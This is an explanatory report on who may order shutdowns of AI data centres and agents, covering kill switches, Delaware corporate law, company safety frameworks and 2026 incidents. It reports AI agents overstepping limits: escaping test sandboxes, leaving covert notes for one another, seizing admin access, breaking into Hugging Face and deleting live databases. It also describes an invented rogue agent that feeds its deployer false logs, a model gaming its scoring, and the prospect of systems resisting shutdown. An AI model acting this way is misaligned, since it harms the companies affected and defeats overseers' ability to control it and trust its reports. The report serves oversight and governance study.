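# Who may order the shutdown of AI data centres, and what checks apply

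## What can be shut down, and who controls each part?

An AI data centre is a building, or group of buildings, containing the specialised computers on which companies train AI models and run them for users, along with the power equipment, cooling and network links those computers need. Shutdown authority is the legal or organisational right to order some or all of this to stop. Nobody holds that right over everything. Different companies often control the model, the computers, the building and the electricity. When the US government wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, it used its power over exports.

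A month later, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step.) Legislators have since proposed "kill switches" for AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares the idea with the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in dangerous conditions. But a refinery stands in one place and usually has one operator. For AI, "kill switch" can mean at least four different acts.

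### Four kinds of stop

*Model withdrawal* means ending access to an AI model while the data centres that served it keep running. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By Anthropic's account, the order covered access to the models and not the machines running them. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. After Anthropic trained a filter against that method, access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

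A *facility shutdown* stops some or all of the computers in a data centre, with the intention or possibility of restarting them. An operator carries out a small facility shutdown when it turns off one hall of servers and restarts them the next day.

*Power disconnection* cuts a data centre off from the electricity grid, but this may not stop the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

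*Decommissioning* permanently retires a data centre or its equipment, for example when a building is ageing. The owner moves the work elsewhere, erases the data and disposes of the hardware.

None of the four necessarily destroys a model. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Anthropic could bring its models back in June because it still had the weights. If a company demolishes a data centre, the models that ran there can keep running in another.

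People also use "AI-run data centre" in two senses. Usually they mean a data centre that hosts AI systems, but they can also mean one in which AI runs the building, by adjusting the cooling, scheduling jobs on the machines or deciding when equipment needs maintenance. One building can be both. A shutdown is meant to stop the hosted AI, but the AI that runs the building may help keep it safe, and whoever turns that AI off needs another way to run the cooling.

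### One agent, several companies

An agent has at least two parts. The model produces text, which may include a request to send an email. A separate, ordinary program reads the request and carries it out, using the passwords and digital keys for the accounts involved. Perez emphasizes this division because the model's output does nothing until the program acts on it, and because the two usually run on servers that belong to different firms.

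In a paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues describe an imaginary AI agent to show how many parties can share control. A *developer*, the company that trains a model and usually controls its weights, licenses one to a mid-sized firm. This firm, the *deployer*, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a *colocation* data centre, where several customers keep their computers in a building that another company runs. That company, the colocation operator, manages the space, power and cooling. It may rent the building from an owner who has nothing to do with computing, and it buys electricity from a utility. If the deployer had rented computers over the internet instead, there would also have been a cloud provider in charge of the machines.

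In the scenario, the agent goes wrong over several weeks. It breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself under the deployer's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the deployer false logs.

The developer has a contract that governs what the deployer may build and sell, but it cannot stop the altered agent directly because it controls neither the agent nor the hardware. The deployer could stop the agent, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The colocation operator can reach the machines, though it has little reason to know what a tenant's software is doing on them. The utility can cut the grid supply, but it knows even less about the software than the colocation operator does.

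The case is invented, so it can't show how often such things happen, but each contract in it is of an ordinary kind. Colgan and colleagues deliberately set it in the middle range of danger, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national emergency. They are concerned with loss of control, which they define, following the research organisation RAND, as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system adequately. They separate this from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in both of those somebody can order an owner to act. They also note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places where a dangerous system could run are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the places where it could have been trained.

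### Where a stop can take effect

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. Colgan and colleagues arrange six responses as a ladder, from monitoring up to cutting grid power, which is the most costly and least precise. The lists overlap, but Perez divides the agent's software more finely, and Colgan and colleagues add the building and its network links. The table below merges the two lists and leaves out monitoring, which doesn't stop an agent by itself. The order of the rows is not a recommended order of action.

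| Where the stop takes effect | Who usually controls it | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer, or another company that serves the model | Instructions the model has already issued; copies on machines the developer does not control |
| The agent's accounts and tools | The deployer; for some credentials, the developer or cloud provider | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route; accounts nobody knew about |
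| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or its cloud provider | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The developer, or another company that serves the model | The agent's program, with requests to other systems already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who acquires them and not how they operate |
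| The data centre as a whole | The data-centre operator | Copies of the model or program in other buildings |
| The data centre's network links | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator | The computers inside, and any network path that the order missed |
| The electricity supply | The utility, the grid operator or the data centre itself | Computers on backup power; anything in other data centres |

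In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, an internal system that can partially stop a research job. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each job has an identifying number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before it answers a request. If a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request, but the job's own code keeps running and can send more. OpenAI says model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* also describes a system that covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, not every product that customers use.

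Some effects of an agent's actions remain whichever part in the table is stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and someone then has to find out whether the money has moved. Perez also lists messages, orders, calendar entries and altered records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough. According to Gulf News, the guidance says organisations may also have to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models. The NCSC wants organisations to keep those parts separate from the start where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

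Stops also differ in breadth. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a stop at the level of physical infrastructure may disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and that broader stops interrupt more unrelated work. For example, turning off a whole colocation building to reach one tenant also shuts down the other tenants' equipment.

How hard it is to switch off an AI system depends on how much of it somebody wants to stop. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a worldwide shutdown almost impossible. Both judgements fit the table. A company can stop what runs on its own machines, provided it knows which machines those are, but it can't switch off copies running on everyone else's.

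### Authority and ability

The table shows who has the technical means to stop something. Feldgoise and colleagues call such a party the "intervention owner" and point out that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The right to order a shutdown is separate and often belongs to someone else.

The government claimed the authority to order the June withdrawal, and Anthropic had the ability to carry it out. In the July break-in, control was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where the attack came from, but it could not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could, but it took four more days to trace the attack to its own agents.

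Ordinary business software presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who shuts down an agent inside a product that a company has bought, the vendor or the customer's head of IT. Either might be able to. A contract can settle who may do so, and it should be in place before the agent does damage such as deleting files.

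Even a party with both the right and the means to shut down a system may not do it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, since a company that stops a system loses money and falls behind its competitors. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a campaigning essay, makes the same complaint about companies and their revenue. People may also fail to act for reasons other than money. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them could have pressed the marked stop button and had the right to.

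### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a power to stop a machine has to specify four things: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The first covers the technical means, including how fast a stop works and what damage it may do. An abrupt halt can cause an accident at a chemical plant, for instance, so operators there shut the process down in a fixed order. The second concerns authority, and the third concerns the trigger, meaning the event or evidence required before anyone may order a stop. The fourth concerns who judges that evidence, and whether that takes an expert.

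These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The stop button halts the steps, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed.

Only the technical question was easy to answer in the June dispute, since Anthropic could cut off access and did. On authority, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based in statute. On evidence, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez regards the central issue as whether the company that built a model or the officials who fear it should have the last word on its safety.

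Agents make all four harder, because the developer, the deployer and the user each see a different part of what the system is doing. Feldgoise and colleagues consider the same problem from the position of an official about to issue an order. That official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive stop that would end it, who controls that stop and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In the colocation scenario, the official would struggle to tell where the incident is coming from, because the only logs are false.

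Unlike an escalator or a chemical plant, a sufficiently capable AI system may act against its own shutdown and corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to order one. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably make a system stop, and that shutdown must therefore depend on controls the system cannot alter, disable or get around.

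## Who inside a company can order a shutdown?

The authority to order a shutdown passes from a company's board of directors through the chief executive to whoever is on duty. Delaware law is a useful example because many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law gives the board the power to manage the company's business, directly or by directing others, and that power includes turning off the company's computers.

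Directors meet too rarely to run the company themselves, so they appoint a chief executive. A written schedule, often called a delegation of authority, sets out which officers may sign a lease, spend a given sum or close a site. The chief executive passes some of this authority on to the heads of infrastructure and security. In an emergency, the company usually puts one person in charge, the *incident commander*, whose instructions override the ordinary reporting lines until the emergency ends. Below the incident commander is the shift engineer in the building, who may have standing permission to turn off a hall of servers that is flooding or overheating.

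The authority to order an emergency stop belongs near the bottom of this chain because a delay can do more damage than a mistaken shutdown usually does. If the shift engineer turns off a hall without good reason, the company loses a few hours of computing and may owe its customers some money. If the engineer first has to reach the chief executive, who knows less about the room, the equipment may burn in the meantime. American safety rules for chemical plants follow the same reasoning by requiring owners to write down which conditions call for an emergency shutdown and to make qualified operators responsible for carrying it out.

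Senior management should decide whether to decommission a data centre. The decision allows time for thought, is hard to reverse, and affects debts, leases and jobs that a shift engineer knows nothing about.

One difficult decision is whether to halt a large training run because the model seems to be misbehaving. The company can restart the run later, but the halt may be expensive, and the evidence may be a few odd entries in a log. If the engineer's authority to order a shutdown was written for fires and floods, it doesn't cover this case.

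### Directors' duties under Delaware law

Courts normally don't second-guess a board's decision to shut down a data centre or keep it running. Under the *business judgment rule*, Delaware judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome. Directors therefore face little legal risk if they halt a profitable system because of a safety warning that turns out to be false, or if they weigh the warning properly and carry on. But the rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly break the law, for example by ignoring a valid shutdown order because the fine would cost less than stopping.

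OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of this type of Delaware company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This legal form gives their boards more freedom to accept the cost of a shutdown, but does not require them to order one.

Directors get less protection when they never considered the question. Delaware courts have recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore warnings from such a system.

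*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. The company had to recall everything it sold and halt production at all its plants. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and had no procedure requiring managers to report bad test results to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that managers' routine compliance work did not amount to board oversight.

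Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery let a similar suit proceed against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances and did not consider grounding the plane. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

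Both courts decided only that the suits could go ahead, not that the directors had done what the complaints alleged. Both companies also made physical products under detailed safety regulation. Model safety looks just as central to a company that sells little besides AI models, but a Delaware court would have to extend these cases to cover it. Even then, the duty would require a board to have a way of hearing about dangerous models and to respond in good faith, but not to order a shutdown.

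In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A head of security who learns of a serious danger and in bad faith keeps it from the board could therefore be personally liable.

Shareholders rarely get a vote on a closure. Section 271 of the Delaware statute requires a majority of the outstanding shares to approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Closing a data centre is none of these, since the company still owns the building, so a board could close a facility on its own authority even if selling it would need a vote. The board would need a vote to dissolve the company, or to sell the equipment after a closure if that amounted to substantially all of the company's assets. Investors can also bargain for a veto. Since 2024 the statute has expressly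 allowed a company to promise certain shareholders, by contract, that it won't take specified actions without their consent.

### Lenders, landlords, partners and customers

Other parties may also hold consent rights or financial claims. A joint-venture agreement may require the partners to vote unanimously for closure. A bank that financed a data centre will often treat abandonment as a default and demand early repayment. A landlord can usually insist on rent even when the tenant's computers are off. Large customers may have contracts that require the operator to pay them if it fails to deliver a guaranteed amount of computing.

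A company's contracts can make it expensive to close a data centre, as with Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of it. Meta leases the campus back for an initial four years and may leave when the term ends. But it guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years, so it could owe the venture a large payment if it leaves.

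These rights restrict decommissioning much more than an emergency stop. A lender can't prevent a shift engineer from turning off a burning rack of servers, and contracts commonly excuse interruptions that protect safety. They are less certain to excuse a long facility shutdown on suspicion that a model is dangerous, because a clause written for fires and storms may not cover it. The operator may have to shut down first and argue about the money afterwards.

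### Safety bodies at the AI developers

The large AI developers have added special bodies to this ordinary chain. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses evidence about dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, a board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

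That committee, the Safety and Security Committee, also has powers under conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, for not objecting when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025. The committee had to stay with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and its chair may not sit on the business's board. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the balancing Delaware ordinarily requires of a public benefit corporation.

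The conditions mention releases explicitly, but to end a training run or take a model out of use, the committee would have to rely on its general power to require safety measures.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and have the right to elect a majority of its board. The Trust can't order a shutdown itself and can only choose directors who might. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. An executive called the responsible scaling officer oversees Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2024 version required this officer and the chief executive to decide together whether a model was safe enough to train further or deploy.

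Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no comparable trust or foundation. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) These councils rank below Google's executives and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

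| Body | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a model already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | It recommends; leadership decides | It recommends; leadership decides | The framework sets out no procedure |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, expressly | Possibly, as a required safety measure | Possibly, as a required safety measure |
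| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Only through the directors it elects | Only through the directors it elects |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Yes, with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy | Yes, with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy | The policy sets out no procedure |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes, by withholding approval | They review the response to a danger; no express power to halt | The framework sets out no procedure |

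### Safety frameworks and models already running

The entries in the last column are mostly weak, and Perez found the same. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and concluded that all three companies commit to delaying or withholding models but make no provision for halting one that is already running.

The wording of the versions he read supports him. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets out three scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing. In two of them, Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Under Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, the company deals with unacceptable risk by withholding deployment, which it decides before anybody uses the model. OpenAI's version 2 has stronger wording, but its commitment also concerns development.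 If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, the highest in the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also lists commitments to halt development among the features that such policies share.

OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable. This promise does cover models already on the market but, as Perez points out, the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

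A developer can turn off its own servers whenever it likes, and OpenAI needed no clause in a framework to stop its agents in July. But a framework could state in advance what would trigger a shutdown, who has to act and what the conditions for restarting are. Without that, the person on call has to work these out during the incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the weeks before the July break-in, people on call at OpenAI had to make that judgement. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and in May some agents began using it to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the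 incident, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around May 26.

On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and their heavy use knocked it offline on July 4. Responders then discovered the intrusion, shut down the compromised system and revoked the agents' credentials. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the cyber evaluations restarted on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

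The agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Perez, citing the outside investigation, says about 1,200 agents were in the test and 700 of them joined the attack.

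Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and began to suspect its own agents only on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had found OpenAI's Artifactory address during its own investigation.

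OpenAI then took nine days to find and stop everything it wanted to stop, even though it had full authority over its own machines. On July 20 it ended the active ExploitGym runs, blocked new ones and cut the test environment's outbound network access. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running the family of research models involved, and they locked away the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that it had since found.

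OpenAI's public products kept running, so its customers noticed nothing. OpenAI set separate restart conditions for each research-model job, with monitoring, a review and limits on network access.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved, but their task did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report. They also believed that OpenAI's redactions had removed important information from what they published.

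The technical report describes the actions of "responders" and says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership, but its account of the response doesn't name anyone who ordered the July stops. It is clearer who made the June decision. The on-call staff, who are not named, left the run going even though they had the best view of what was happening. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

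OpenAI also now requires its responders to pause any activity that its monitoring software flags as dangerous, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Under this rule, the staff on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. This stop rule for running systems has a trigger and a deadline, but it is part of OpenAI's incident procedure and has no counterpart in version 2 of its safety framework. OpenAI eventually wants software to carry out some shutdowns without waiting for a person.

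### The pauses of August and September 2026

On August 7, while still dealing with the first problem, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet tighter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Perez notes that development continued. OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level. The pause was narrower than that, though OpenAI had said only that Astra might be at that level.

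On August 18 OpenAI went further, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its new caution to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. For models it meant to deploy, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Astra began reaching selected customers on September 3.

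Resuming involved new monitoring, with an overhead of about 20 percent of computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

The September pause followed another escape, in which an agent got around a misconfigured control on internet addresses during a training run and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In June, agents had kept going for more than a week after the first security alert. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. That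 is encouraging, but engineers had built the system with that incident in mind.

OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in September. By its terms, the pause did not apply to less capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so it is not entirely clear what triggered it.

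OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. The requirement would apply to runs already under way as well as new ones. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from one stage of development to the next, and OpenAI considered it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It was also withholding a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public, but this did not halt anything already in use.

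OpenAI presented all these pauses as company decisions. Its November post adds that the Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, but does not establish whether either body ruled on any particular pause.

Anthropic's pauses attracted less attention. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. In a post on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In the same post, Perez found two earlier delays that Anthropic had not made public at the time. In February it had undone part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding that the model was gaming its scoring system, and in April it had frozen the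 environments it used for production training. Anthropic, too, described these as its own decisions.

OpenAI also delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks. The company said safety incidents were unrelated to the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. In the same article, OpenAI's leaders complain that their pause put them at a competitive disadvantage and that they couldn't tell whether other laboratories were applying similar standards.

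All of these pauses affected training, testing or internal use, and none of them, at either company, took away a model that customers were already using. In June, Anthropic did withdraw two models that were already in use, but it was responding to a government order to bar foreign nationals from them.

### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which the companies agree to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will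 receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Perez found no stop provision in the Accord. A board committee that must see problems "remediated" might well decide that a model has to be turned off, but the Accord doesn't specify who could give the order or on what evidence.

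For companies incorporated in Delaware, the committee could still have legal consequences. A board that has one can answer the complaint in *Marchand* that safety information never reached the directors. But if an auditor warns the committee about a dangerous model and the directors knowingly do nothing, shareholders could use the written warning as evidence in a lawsuit against them.

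## Can an automated system decide to shut infrastructure down?

Equipment in data centres shuts down every day without a human decision. A circuit breaker opens when too much current flows through it. A processor slows down as it heats up and shuts off at a temperature its manufacturer chose. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers, normally starts moving work off a machine about five minutes after the machine stops responding. Cloud customers also use software that turns off rented machines when demand falls.

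Engineers set these limits in advance, and the equipment applies them. An AI agent is harder to predict because it may take a step that no engineer had considered. Fixed rules can also have very large effects. When a power line failed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their backup supplies, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid. The sudden loss of demand disturbed the voltage, and data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts then disconnected too. Nobody ordered the disconnections. Each site's equipment was protecting that site's computers. Henry's *Large Load Risk* treats such events as a danger to grid stability.

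A 2024 disturbance in the same region lasted longer because two automatic systems interacted. After a fault, a power line tries to reconnect itself, and each failed attempt can make the voltage dip again. Power Magazine explains that equipment inside the data centres was counting the dips. Such equipment typically moves a site to backup power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1.26 gigawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed away for hours. NERC's *Incident Review* attributes the losses to the data centres' own protective systems, after discussions with their owners. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.)

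An automatic stop can also come too late. On July 15, 2026, the grid voltage at a Dutch data centre that hosts Google services dropped for three milliseconds. Google Cloud (2026) reports that breakers tripped, a backup power system failed and a controller for the cooling plant went offline, so the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart. Construction work had put the spare cooling plant out of use. Just over an hour after the fault, six storage clusters shut down automatically because of the heat. Staff began turning off other machines about an hour and a half later, when the hall had reached 44°C, above the safe limit. The disruption lasted almost 15 hours. Google plans, among other fixes, to improve automatic shutdown for halls that heat up quickly.

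### AI in the cooling system

Google did not link the Dutch failure to AI, though it has used AI to run cooling at other sites for years. In 2016 its DeepMind laboratory described software that recommended settings for operators to apply. In 2018 Google announced that it had let the software adjust the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the settings that save the most energy within safety limits. Google reported average savings of about 30 percent. In 2024 Meta described a smaller trial that cut its supply fans' energy use by 20 percent.

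At Google, the building's ordinary controls check each instruction from the AI before applying it, and operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the building to its older rules. Neither company described giving the AI authority to turn off a hall of servers.

These arrangements depend on staff being able to take over when automation fails. In the Netherlands, staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual. In another Google Cloud outage, a controller indicated a healthy electricity supply when both feeds were dead, so it never started the generators. Staff tried to move the load to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked them, and the batteries ran out before staff finished moving it another way. An operator needs a manual control that doesn't depend on the controller it is meant to override.

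### Whose act is it in law?

An automated shutdown is legally the act of the company that uses the software. A program can't sit on a Delaware corporation's board, because state law requires every director to be a natural person. An "AI agent" isn't an agent in the legal sense either. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other tool.

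Statutes on electronic commerce take a similar approach to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review. Under the Act, two companies' programs can make a binding contract even if no one at either company knew about it. A program that cancelled a lease of computing capacity could therefore bind the company that ran it. Turning off a server is not a transaction, so a court would apply ordinary contract and negligence law.

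Companies have had little success blaming the software. In 2024 Air Canada in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

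A customer whose service goes down may also recover much less than it lost, because cloud contracts usually offer credits against future bills and cap the provider's total liability. New York's highest court held in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a case about a fire-alarm company, that such caps don't protect a company that was grossly negligent. A customer could argue that giving an untested agent unrestricted access to live systems is grossly negligent, but it would have to show something close to reckless indifference.

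### Outages caused by agents and automation

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that supplies software to car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found a digital key on the user's machine and used it to instruct Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete the storage volume. Railway's system accepted the key and did so immediately.

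In a post copied on Readwise, the founder of PocketOS complained that there had been no confirmation step. He believed the backups were gone too, leaving him with a three-month-old copy, and more than 30 hours later he still did not have his data back. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered it.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and accepts part of the blame. The backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. The key gave access to the customer's entire account, partly because Railway made that kind the easiest to create. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older route the agent used had no delay. Since the key belonged to PocketOS, a court would probably treat the instruction as PocketOS's own, though the company could still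 have argued that Railway's system was badly designed.

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about an earlier case. The newspaper reported that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured permissions. It says the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking AWS spending in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

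Amazon's reply to reports of the December outage doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that any tool or person with the same permissions could have caused the same problem. That may be so, but The Decoder reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same level of permission as human operators, with no compulsory review by a colleague until after the incidents. Abdelwahab suggests treating agents differently from people because an agent may not know that a system is keeping a business running, and tends to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. The dispute matters little for Amazon's legal position because the company is responsible for both the tool and the engineer.

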